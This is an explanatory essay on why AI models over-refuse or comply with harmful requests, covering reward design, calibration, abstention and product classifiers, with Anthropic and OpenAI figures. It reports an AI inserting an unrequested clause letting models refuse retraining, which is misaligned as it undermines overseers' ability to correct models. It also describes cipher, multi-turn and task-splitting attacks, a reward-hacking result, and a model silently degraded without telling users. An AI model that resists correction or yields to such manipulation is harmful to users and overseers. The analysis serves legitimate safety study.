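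The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a judge model that had access to the policy scoring the final answers. They hid the reasoning from the judge to avoid rewarding reasoning that merely looked good to it.

One of the paper's examples shows why understanding matters. A user encodes a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher, which hides any trigger words, and asks the model to decode it and reply in the same cipher. The request is for untraceable payment methods that would help the operator of a pornographic website avoid detection by the police. The model deciphers the text, identifies the encoding as an attempt to get round its rules, recalls the relevant policy and refuses. A model that could not read the cipher could not have made that judgement, although it could not have given much help either.

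OpenAI used this approach for its o-series of reasoning models. When it announced the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024, it reported that the model replied safely to 93.4% of difficult harmful prompts, including attempts to trick it, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. o1-preview also answered more of the harmless prompts in XSTest (97.6%, up from 92.4%) and in OpenAI's own collection of harmless borderline prompts (93%, up from 91%).

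Both kinds of error fell, as the view predicts. But o1-preview differed from GPT-4o in both general reasoning ability and safety training, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The two may also depend on each other, since a written policy is of little use to a model that can't apply it to new cases.

### Rewarding a safe answer

Better reasoning doesn't help when the request contains no evidence of intent. A shopkeeper who wants to know which shoplifting methods to look out for may use the same words as a thief. A model that must either answer fully or refuse will treat both people alike, so it will either refuse the shopkeeper or help the thief.

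OpenAI's next method, safe completions, reduces the need to guess who is asking. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues described it in August 2025 in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The policy now concerns what the answer contains, and the model can answer in full, give general help while leaving out details that would make harm easier, or refuse and suggest something safer.

The model first learns from examples of reasoning about these options. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for the answer's safety and one for its helpfulness. For example, a flat refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.2. General guidance might score 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. A complete set of dangerous instructions might score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0. Training therefore favours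 the most helpful answer that is still safe. A refusal that gives reasons and offers an alternative also gets a higher reward than a flat one.

OpenAI illustrated the difference with a question that a display technician or someone building a bomb could ask: how much electrical energy does it take to ignite a firework? Its older model o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, gave the figures. GPT-5, trained with safe completions, withheld them and offered safer guidance.

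Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3, and also trained two experimental models, one with each method. Safe completions made answers to such dual-use requests safer, and the remaining unsafe answers were less severe. Helpfulness also improved. Because the comparison was controlled, it gives stronger evidence than the o1-preview figures that the training method itself had an effect.

A model trained in this way will refuse less often even if it is just as careful about dangerous details. Its errors are also likely to differ, as it may give a partial answer with slightly too much detail rather than wrongly refusing or wrongly complying.

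### Anthropic's models in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from the September 1, 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic tested several models on single harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The prompts covered 16 policy areas, such as illegal substances and targeted violence, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. For harmful requests, the card reports the harmless response rate, which is the share of replies that did not help with the harm and can include replies that were not refusals.

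Anthropic ran the tests through its API, the interface for software developers, with no system prompt. It also ran them in its chat service, Claude.ai, whose system prompt includes safety instructions. Neither setting included the finished product's safety classifiers.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless responses to harmful requests, API | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai | Harmless responses to harmful requests, Claude.ai |
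|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 96.67% | 1.54% | 99.20% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 96.34% | 0.47% | 98.54% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 96.94% | 0.59% | 99.54% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 94.67% | 0.34% | 99.53% |

The rows run roughly from the least to the most capable model. In its card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic places that model below its Opus and Mythos classes. The rows are not in order of release, since Fable 5 came out in June, before Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 after these tests.

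The API results for the first three models fit the view well. Sonnet 5 refused about one harmless request in 170, Opus 5 about one in 1,100 and Fable 5 about one in 10,000, while their harmless response rates stayed within 0.6 percentage points of one another. Fable 5 helped with slightly fewer harmful requests than Sonnet 5, but it should have helped with more if it had reached its low over-refusal rate only by being less strict.

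Fable 5.1 does not fit this view well. It refused none of the harmless requests, but it gave harmful help in 5.33% of cases, compared with 3.06% for Fable 5. This increase of about three quarters is well outside the margins of error. It did not come with a large reduction in mistaken refusals, because Fable 5 already made hardly any.

On Claude.ai, by contrast, Fable 5.1 did as well as Fable 5 on harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's rate of harmful answers from 5.33% to 0.47%, a much larger change than any difference between the four models. It also raised the model's rate of refusing harmless requests from zero to 0.34%. If 1% of requests were harmful, the prompt would cause about seven mistaken refusals for each harmful answer it prevented. The real number is probably lower, because every harmless request in the test touched on a sensitive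 subject and most everyday requests do not.

These rates allow a rough estimate of discrimination, *d′*, if each harmless response to a harmful request counts as a refusal. On Claude.ai, *d′* rises with capability, from about 4.6 for Sonnet 5 to 4.8 for Opus 5, 5.1 for Fable 5 and 5.3 for Fable 5.1. On the API, it rises from 4.4 to 4.9 to 5.6 for the first three models, but it can't be calculated for Fable 5.1, whose measured over-refusal rate is exactly zero. To match Fable 5, Fable 5.1 would need a true over-refusal rate of about one in 29,000. The API figures therefore can't show whether Fable 5.1 distinguishes requests less well than Fable 5 or is only less strict. The Claude.ai figures suggest that it is only less strict.

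Small differences in these results are weak evidence, because Anthropic wrote the prompts and graded the replies, and over-refusal is now so rare in this test that there is little left to measure. Fable 5.1 also always reasons before it answers, whereas for models that let users turn reasoning off, Anthropic averaged the results with reasoning on and off. The four models may also differ in how they were trained, so the pattern can't be attributed to capability alone.

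### Why Fable 5.1 gave more harmful answers

Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Anthropic found that the model typically failed by refusing the explicit request and then adding practical detail in the name of reducing harm. In one case it declined to give a dose for an injection but described in detail how to make injecting safer.

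This is the kind of error to expect from a model that looks for a safe way to help. It had recognised the danger, since it refused the central request, but then gave more detail than the grading allowed. Many of the failing replies also discouraged drug use. Anthropic says it grades this test strictly to catch a wide range of possible failures. A health worker who advises drug users might prefer some of these replies to a refusal, so the fall in the score may overstate the increase in harm.

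Results on child safety, where there is less room for a partly helpful answer, support this reading. Through the API, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.90% of single harmful requests, and Fable 5 to all of them. Neither model refused any of the harmless requests.

The pattern also appeared in other models. Anthropic reported that Opus 5, released in July, had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but that its replies in long conversations tended to be longer and more detailed than desirable. Opus 5.5 was released three weeks after Fable 5.1 and matches or exceeds that model on many capability tests. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests but gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

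### Danger that emerges over a conversation

Single requests are the easiest case for a model that understands context, because all the context is in one message. Anthropic also tests long conversations in which another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers the conversation towards something harmful. The company's policy experts write the user's persona, aims and tactics, and a bad reply at any point counts against the model being tested.

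In this case, the more capable model did not recognise danger better. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 73% of conversations about biological weapons, compared with 94% for Fable 5. In conversations about tracking and surveillance, the rates were 73% for Fable 5.1 and 96% for Fable 5. The Claude.ai system prompt narrowed the gap on biological weapons, with Fable 5.1 at 89% and Fable 5 at 92%. Overall, however, Anthropic judged the two models' results in long conversations comparable.

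Reviewers who read the transcripts found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes gave in after refusing. It was also somewhat more easily persuaded by a respectable framing. For example, it was slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user called this an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic's separate automated audit found that the model was more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check.

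A better understanding of context can undermine a model's caution. If the model accepts that a historian may have good reasons for an otherwise alarming request, a user with bad intentions can pretend to be a historian. A cruder model that reacted to the word "extremist" would refuse too many harmless requests, but it would be harder to persuade with a false story.

The same transcripts also include the selective refusals that the view predicts. In a test about influence operations, the model helped write legitimate messages for a social media campaign but refused to produce the coordinated posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people.

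Some dangers can't be recognised from any single conversation. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, spent about 74 hours trying to make it reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. Its testers reported 11 possible successes. In ten of them, the testers had split the job into requests that were each educational or defensive, without showing the model the target or the overall aim. Six of the ten produced no working attack, and the other four succeeded only with the help of a second, less capable model. Because each request was acceptable, a model that recognised danger better would have had no more reason to refuse.

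### Releases that traded one error for the other

Other comparisons between releases look more like changes in strictness than improvements in telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Sonnet 5 was more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and also more cautious. On cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, it refused malicious requests much more reliably, but Anthropic found that it also over-refused more. Opus 5.5 was also more capable than its predecessor, but it was less cautious. Anthropic reports that, when working as an agent, it helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often.

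The 2025 results are just as uneven. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. Its successor, Opus 4.5, reached 99.78%, but refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The mistaken refusals were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. That rate is still far below the 73% that Claude 2.1 refused on OR-Bench, although the two tests use different prompts. Anthropic also revises its tests regularly, so Fable 5.1's score of 94.67% does not mean that it is less safe than Opus 4.1.

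### Complaints from users

Users have sometimes had a worse experience than these rates suggest. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, people complained that it refused too often. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) notes that Claude Code users filed 35 reports of unwarranted refusals that month, more than in any earlier month on record.

These thirty-five reports are weak evidence about the model's judgement. They could reflect a growing number of users, and the model was available for only the second half of the month. Users may also be unable to tell whether the model refused or a safety classifier blocked the request. Still, programmers work on tasks that the standard test prompts may not represent, and a model can do well on those prompts while misjudging ordinary security work.

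Three months later, users complained about Opus 5 for reasons other than refusals. According to Maier, they said that it buried answers in explanation and rewrote large parts of a program to fix a small bug. In both cases, the model had misread what they wanted. A model can thus be good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and still misjudge the purpose of a harmless one.

In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (December 2026), the researcher describes using Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model more willing to accept correction and retraining, even in extreme cases. Opus 5.5 wrote the instructions for generating the documents but added a clause that let a model decline to carry out changes it found abhorrent. Lundqvist had not asked for the exception and found it only after the experiment failed. A standard test of over-refusal would have scored the reply as full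 compliance. This is one person's experience, and the clause may have been a careless addition.

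## The view that training rewards, not capability, set the level of caution

On this view, models differ in caution mainly because developers reward different behaviour in post-training. Two companies could start with equally capable models and, by rewarding different behaviour, end up with one chatbot that refuses a tenth of harmless requests and another that refuses almost none. If the view is right, caution should change sharply when a developer changes the rewards, and only slightly when a model gets bigger but the rewards stay the same.

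### How comparisons become a refusal threshold

In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices and supplies the scores for reinforcement learning. In Constitutional AI, a variant that Anthropic developed, a language model makes many of the comparisons using a list of written principles.

The reward model learns from these comparisons to give each reply a score. Usually, the predicted chance that a rater prefers a reply with score *r*₁ to one with score *r*₂ is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. If raters almost always prefer refusing to giving bomb-making instructions, the refusal's score must be several points higher to match their choices.

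The scores used in training imply a refusal threshold, even if nobody specifies one. If helping with a harmless request scores 1, helping with a harmful one scores −9, and any refusal scores 0, then refusing has the higher expected score when the probability that a request is harmful is above 10%, as in the earlier example. A heavier penalty for harmful help would lower this threshold.

Rewarding helpfulness makes a model less cautious. Suppose raters also give refusing a harmless request −1 instead of 0, so that helping scores 2 points more than refusing. If harmful help still scores −9, the probability of harm above which refusing scores better rises from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%. The model then refuses less often, even though its capability hasn't changed.

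### Too few harmless look-alikes

A heavy penalty causes the most over-refusal when the training data contain few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Suppose 100 training prompts contain the word "kill", of which 90 are harmful and 10 are about stopping computer programs. If the model scores 1 for answering a harmless prompt, −9 for answering a harmful one and 0 for refusing, it would get 10 − 810 = −800 by answering all of them, 0 by refusing all of them and 10 by telling them apart. Refusing every prompt that contains the word therefore gains 800 of the 810 points available over answering everything, so there is little pressure to learn the distinction.

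With 900 more harmless prompts containing "kill", refusing everything still scores 0, but answering everything scores 910 − 810 = 100, and answering only the harmless ones scores 910. Blanket refusal is now the worst of the three policies, even though the penalty for harm hasn't changed, and the model can score much higher by understanding the request.

Some of Al Hasan and Biswas's results fit this account. Llama-3-8B refused to reply to a message whose writer was proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos. Protection against hateful prompts about disabled people was often weaker. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that the safety data contained many examples of hate against prominent groups and few about disability, but they could not inspect the data.

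### An audit of 21 open models

These results come from an audit in which Al Hasan and Biswas collected more than 7.1 million replies from 21 open models. The prompts came from OR-Bench, XSTest and two collections about demographic groups, ToxiGen (which includes hate speech) and BOLD (mostly harmless sentence openings from Wikipedia). A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer, and the researchers calculated each model's rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance.

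The rate at which models refused harmless requests had almost no correlation (−0.032) with the rate at which they helped with harmful ones. If the models had differed only in strictness, the correlation would have been clearly negative. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures. On OR-Bench, it refused 41% of harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of harmful ones.

The table shows the OR-Bench results for three of the families.

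| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.38% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.85% | 4.30% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.91% | 0.33% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.32% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.13% | 15.69% |

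Llama-3-8B over-refused about 40 times as often as DeepSeek-R1-7B, which gave unsafe answers about 100 times as often as Llama-3-8B. The two models are about the same size, so parameter count cannot explain these differences, but their pretraining also differed. DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B make a cleaner comparison because both started from the same Alibaba pretrained model, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning examples to make its version. Both refused almost the same small share of harmless requests, but DeepSeek-R1-32B gave unsafe answers to 16% of harmful requests and Qwen-2.5-32B to none. Since the models had the same size and pretraining, post-training must account for the difference.

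Al Hasan and Biswas also concluded that model families behave similarly from one generation to the next. On ToxiGen, Llama-2-7B refused 6.62% of harmless prompts and Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61%, and both gave almost no unsafe answers. The Qwen models refused few harmless prompts in every generation. Because behaviour stayed similar while architecture and scale changed, Al Hasan and Biswas attribute it to each company's post-training.

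The evidence for this stability is weak. Llama-3-8B, released between the two Llama models, refused 17.08% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts, about twice as many as either of them. On OR-Bench, the Llama family went from one of the strictest to one of the most permissive. The differences between families were also not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance), because the audit covered only a few generations of each. Meta may well have changed its rewards between releases. That would be consistent with the view, but it would also make a model's family a poor guide to the rewards used to train it.

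The audit included no closed models such as GPT or Claude, and every prompt was in English. The harmful compliance figures also depend on the judge. The two judges' rates had a correlation of only 0.356, compared with 0.990 for over-refusal. The table uses the ratings from Llama-3.3-70B, which judged its own replies as well as the other models'. Even so, the choice of judge is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between the two 32-billion-parameter models.

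### Why guessing pays

Rewards can also discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know something. The best-known account, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), starts with pretraining. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn, so a model that has rarely or never seen someone's birthday can only produce a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues prove that for arbitrary facts like these, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate will be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of all birthdays wrong.

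The proof treats generating text as a harder version of answering a yes-or-no question. It takes a list in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and classifies each one as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. Kalai and colleagues show that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. When nothing distinguishes a true birthday from a false one, the model classifies birthdays badly, so it must also do badly when generating them.

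Post-training could fix this by teaching the model to say "I don't know". However, most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right expects *p* points from guessing and none from abstaining, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday is worth making. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score of a guess is then

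*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* > *t*. This is the earlier rule for when to answer, with the harm of an error, *k*, set to *t* / (1 − *t*).

If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. For a model that is 60% sure, a guess has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Under plain accuracy scoring, the same guess has an expected score of +0.6.

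Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still rate "I don't know" below an answer containing made-up facts. Developers use test scores to choose between training methods, datasets and versions of a model, so the scores can affect caution even though they aren't training rewards. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers discourages abstention more directly, because the reward is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. That would explain why models tested on AbstentionBench abstained less after reasoning training.

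OpenAI's post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong and abstained on 1. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and abstained on 52. The older model is slightly more accurate, but it gives 49 more wrong answers for 2 more right ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 4% as much harm as a right answer does good.

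The newer model was far more cautious than the older one, although it knew at least as much. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the research published in *Nature*, that the newer model became the more accurate of the two when the questions stated how they would be scored. The example shows that abstention can rise without a loss of knowledge, but it cannot show that rewards caused the rise, because OpenAI changed more than the rewards between the two releases.

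In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues also tested how accuracy scoring affects a developer's choices. They had four leading models of 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28 in 100 to 9, but right answers also fell, from 71 to 61. Accuracy fell for the other three models as well, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have rejected a method that prevents many errors. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers they tested. This included a penalty of zero, where the models used the second answer to help pick the better one instead of abstaining.

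Stating the penalty helped less than it should have. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But without the consistency check, each scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, which is worse than if it had never answered.

### Confidence from one training stage to the next

People's preferences may reward confident wording even when nobody intends it. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper about confident falsehoods in chatbots, argues that raters tend to mark down replies that admit uncertainty or refuse to answer, and often choose a confident, slightly wrong reply over an accurate, hedged one, so the reward model learns to score confidence highly. The paper does not measure this mechanism. Comparing models before and after each stage of training provides better evidence.

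In 2023, OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-4's calibration before and after reinforcement learning, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but it matched less closely after reinforcement learning. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the paper, argues in a talk of the same name that post-training destroys calibration because it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a mistake.

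Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traced the change through the open training recipes of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Their developers had released versions of each model after fine-tuning on examples, after training on preferences between replies, and at the end of post-training. Moon asked each version 500 multiple-choice questions and measured overconfidence as the average probability it gave its chosen option minus the share of questions it got right.

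Overconfidence rose in all four recipes between the first two stages, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy fell by only 0.005. A model that had averaged 70% confidence would now average about 79% without being right more often. Since accuracy barely changed, a change in capability is unlikely to explain the rise in overconfidence.

"Destroys" looks too strong for these models, though, because preference training inflated their confidence without removing the information behind it. The models still separated their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as before the training, and Moon could remove most of the added overconfidence by rescaling all of a model's probabilities with a single number. When Moon told the models how much credit they would get for abstaining, they scored better after preference training than before it in all four recipes.

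The study covered four small models with similar training. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 share nearly the same recipe, and the preference data for all four models come from effectively two sources. Moon also compared models that other people had trained, so other changes between the two stages could have contributed to the result.

### Training models to abstain

If rewards can make models overconfident, they should also be able to make them decline to answer. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested this on three models that take images as well as text: InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They asked the models 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying picture. They call declining to answer these questions "refusal", although the reason is missing evidence rather than possible harm.

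Suresh and colleagues compared versions of several models given further training with four methods on 10,000 examples. Before this training, the models held back on 14% to 35% of the questions. Two of the methods, ordinary fine-tuning and a preference method called ORPO, raised the rate to between 84% and 95%. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL model had held back 13 percentage points more often than the 2-billion-parameter one before the training, but either method raised both models' rates by at least 60 points. Another preference method, DPO, raised the rate from 35% to 89% in the Qwen model but only from 27% to 31% in the larger InternVL model, so the effect of a training method depends on the model it starts from.

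Many of the new abstentions also attempted an answer. With ORPO, this happened in up to a third of the smaller InternVL model's replies. The models had learned to say they were declining more thoroughly than they had learned to withhold an answer. None of the trained versions refused any of 176 requests to describe a picture, so they had not learned to refuse everything. But requests to describe a picture are easy to recognise as answerable, and a harder test would have used answerable questions that closely resembled the unanswerable ones.

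Moon's training experiment suggests that too few examples of answering can cause the opposite error, making a model abstain too often. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded a threshold in the prompt. The training prompts used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and at 0.9 the model was trained to answer only 3.3% of the questions. When Moon then set the threshold to 0.75, the tuned model abstained on 94% to 95% of the questions that the original had answered correctly with an estimated chance above 0.75. This resembles the over-refusal that comes from training on too few harmless requests that look harmful. In a single run with Qwen2.5-7B, the model was trained to answer 29% of the questions at 0.9, and at 0.75 it scored better than it would have by always abstaining.

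The behaviour OLMo 3 had learned also depended on the wording of the prompt. At the 0.75 threshold, the tuned model answered 1% of questions, but it answered 93% to 94% once Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words." Across the main study's 12 copies, which had no extra training, a line telling the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changed the abstention rate. A high abstention rate can therefore result from the prompt's wording rather than a judgement about the question.

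Rewards meant to make models report their confidence honestly can also have unintended effects. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with one such reward learned to give up on some questions and answer others. On one question, it gave up in six of eight attempts. The paper calls this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend.

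### Refusals before post-training

Some models refuse harmful requests before any post-training, so post-training is not the only source of caution. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three "base" models, which had only been pretrained, on 100 harmful instructions. The base models refused 48% on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless instructions.

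To find the source of these refusals inside Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Kissane and colleagues computed a "refusal direction" from harmful and harmless prompts, much as Itai and colleagues later did. Adding it made the base models refuse more, and removing it almost eliminated their refusals. A direction taken from the chat version also worked in the base version, which suggests that post-training had strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

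The base models may have learned to refuse from other chatbots. Both Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining data may include its refusals, and developers now often filter those data or add synthetic text. LLaMA 1 7B is a better test because its web data predate ChatGPT, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. However, its refusals were short and blunt, and the refusal directions transferred less well between it and its chat version. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers reported that Pythia 12B, an older open model, refused 13% of harmful requests, and all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant. A base model continues the text it is given, and people who write dialogue may expect an assistant to decline some requests.

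These results weaken the claim that rewards create refusal from nothing, but post-training still has a large effect. It raised refusals of harmful requests from 48% to 90% without raising refusals of harmless ones, which greater strictness alone would not explain. The chat models' refusals separated the two kinds of request better, with *d′*, the signal detection measure of that separation, rising from about 1.8 to 3.2. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions, though, so we can learn little from them about borderline cases. The counts are also rough, because a program looked for phrases such as "I cannot" at the start of a reply, and small changes to the prompt can greatly change what a base model writes.

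### Distinctions that rewards cannot create

Rewards can teach a model to treat two requests differently only if the model can tell them apart. In the example with the word "kill", only a model that understands what a computer process is can reach the best score of 910. Changing the rewards for a model without that knowledge can only move it between refusing too much and refusing too little. Capability would then limit how good the trade-off can be, and rewards would determine where the model ends up within that limit.

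The Qwen-2.5 results fit this description. The 32-billion-parameter model made fewer errors of both kinds than the 7-billion-parameter one, which a change in strictness alone would not produce. But Alibaba may have trained the two sizes differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capability as an experiment with the same training at each size would.

Moon found a similar limit with factual questions. The tuned OLMo 3 model chose which questions to answer no better than a policy based on how often other models got each question right. It had apparently learned which questions are hard in general rather than which answers it knew. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better when Moon trained it on estimates of its own chance of being right than on estimates of another model's, so small models can learn some of this self-knowledge.

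OpenAI argues that models need less capability to recognise their limits than to answer correctly. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, but a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. Deciding when to abstain therefore becomes harder when a model goes from no knowledge to partial knowledge, and rewards that favour guessing do little to teach it to decide well.

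## The view that companies make their strongest models more cautious

On this view, companies add stricter safeguards as their models improve. A company can make a chatbot stricter without retraining the model by adding a safety classifier that blocks certain requests. When a model can do more damage, its developer has a reason to accept more mistaken refusals, so the product becomes stricter even if the underlying model does not. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the best case to study because both run on the same model with different safeguards.

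### Why a fallback makes blocking cheaper

The refusal threshold, *b* / (*b* + *c*), falls if *c*, the harm from helping the wrong person, grows faster than *b*, the value of helping everyone else. This is plausible in some fields. In biology, for example, the best model is only slightly more useful than the second best to a patient who wants a blood test explained, but it might be much more useful to someone designing a weapon.

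A fallback lowers the threshold further, because a mistaken block then costs a harmless user only the difference between two answers. Let *b*′ be the value of the weaker model's answer to a harmless user, and *c*′ the harm that the weaker model could do. Blocking loses *b* − *b*′ if the request is harmless and prevents *c* − *c*′ if it is harmful, so it is the better choice when

*h* > (*b* − *b*′) / ((*b* − *b*′) + (*c* − *c*′)).

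The table works this out for some invented values.

| Arrangement | Value lost by a mistaken block | Harm prevented by a correct block | Block if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, outright refusal | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Stronger model, outright refusal | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Stronger model, fallback to the weaker one | 0.2 | 90 | 0.2% |
| Stronger model, fallback to one that could do the same harm | 0.2 | 0 | Never |

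A developer with a good fallback should block a type of request even if only one in 400 is harmful. But blocking achieves nothing if an attacker can get the same help from another model. How strict a developer should be therefore depends on how far its model is ahead of the alternatives, not just on how capable the model is.

### One model, two products

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its most capable class of models, only to a small group of organisations that defend or run critical software. It called this arrangement Project Glasswing. On June 9 it released the next model to Glasswing partners as Mythos 5 and to the public as Fable 5, which had additional safety classifiers.

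Anthropic said at the launch that the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. When a classifier flagged a request in the chat service, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to the Anthropic system card, the API blocked flagged requests by default, and developers had to set up the fallback to Opus 4.8 themselves.

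Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers, which sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, were stricter than it would have liked. It wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the alternative was to delay the public release by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had more confidence in its guardrails. The strict filter made it harder to get answers to biology and chemistry requests, but it let the public use the model for everything else.

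Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It prohibits work that mainly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), because its classifiers cannot determine whether a user has permission. "Low-risk dual use", such as scanning public systems, is mostly defensive, but Anthropic blocks a large fraction of it. It does not intend to block ordinary work such as debugging, though its classifiers sometimes do.

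Anthropic calls the harmless requests that it knowingly blocks a "safety margin". In signal detection terms, blocking them is the result of a stricter cut-off. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic's tests give some support to the claim that the stakes had risen. In one exercise, six teams used Mythos 5 to plan a defence of rice crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with only general microbiologists did better than all three teams that included specialists in plant disease, though six teams are too few to prove much. Anthropic judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of biological weapon, but found this much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

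Without the product's classifiers, Fable 5 refused hardly any harmless requests, so almost all of the new caution came from the classifiers rather than the model itself.

Trusted access, in which a company checks who the users are and then relaxes the safeguards for them, lowers *h*, although a harmful answer remains just as harmful. If 5% of anonymous requests for a working exploit are malicious, but only 0.1% of those from vetted security firms are, a developer with a threshold of 0.2% should block the anonymous requests and answer the firms. Anthropic first gave trusted access to its Glasswing partners and later opened verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

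### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on requests to help build frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train the largest models. In the first version of the system card, Anthropic justified the restriction by citing recent models' ability to accelerate their own development (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic made Fable 5 less effective at these requests without telling the user, instead of passing them to Opus 4.8.

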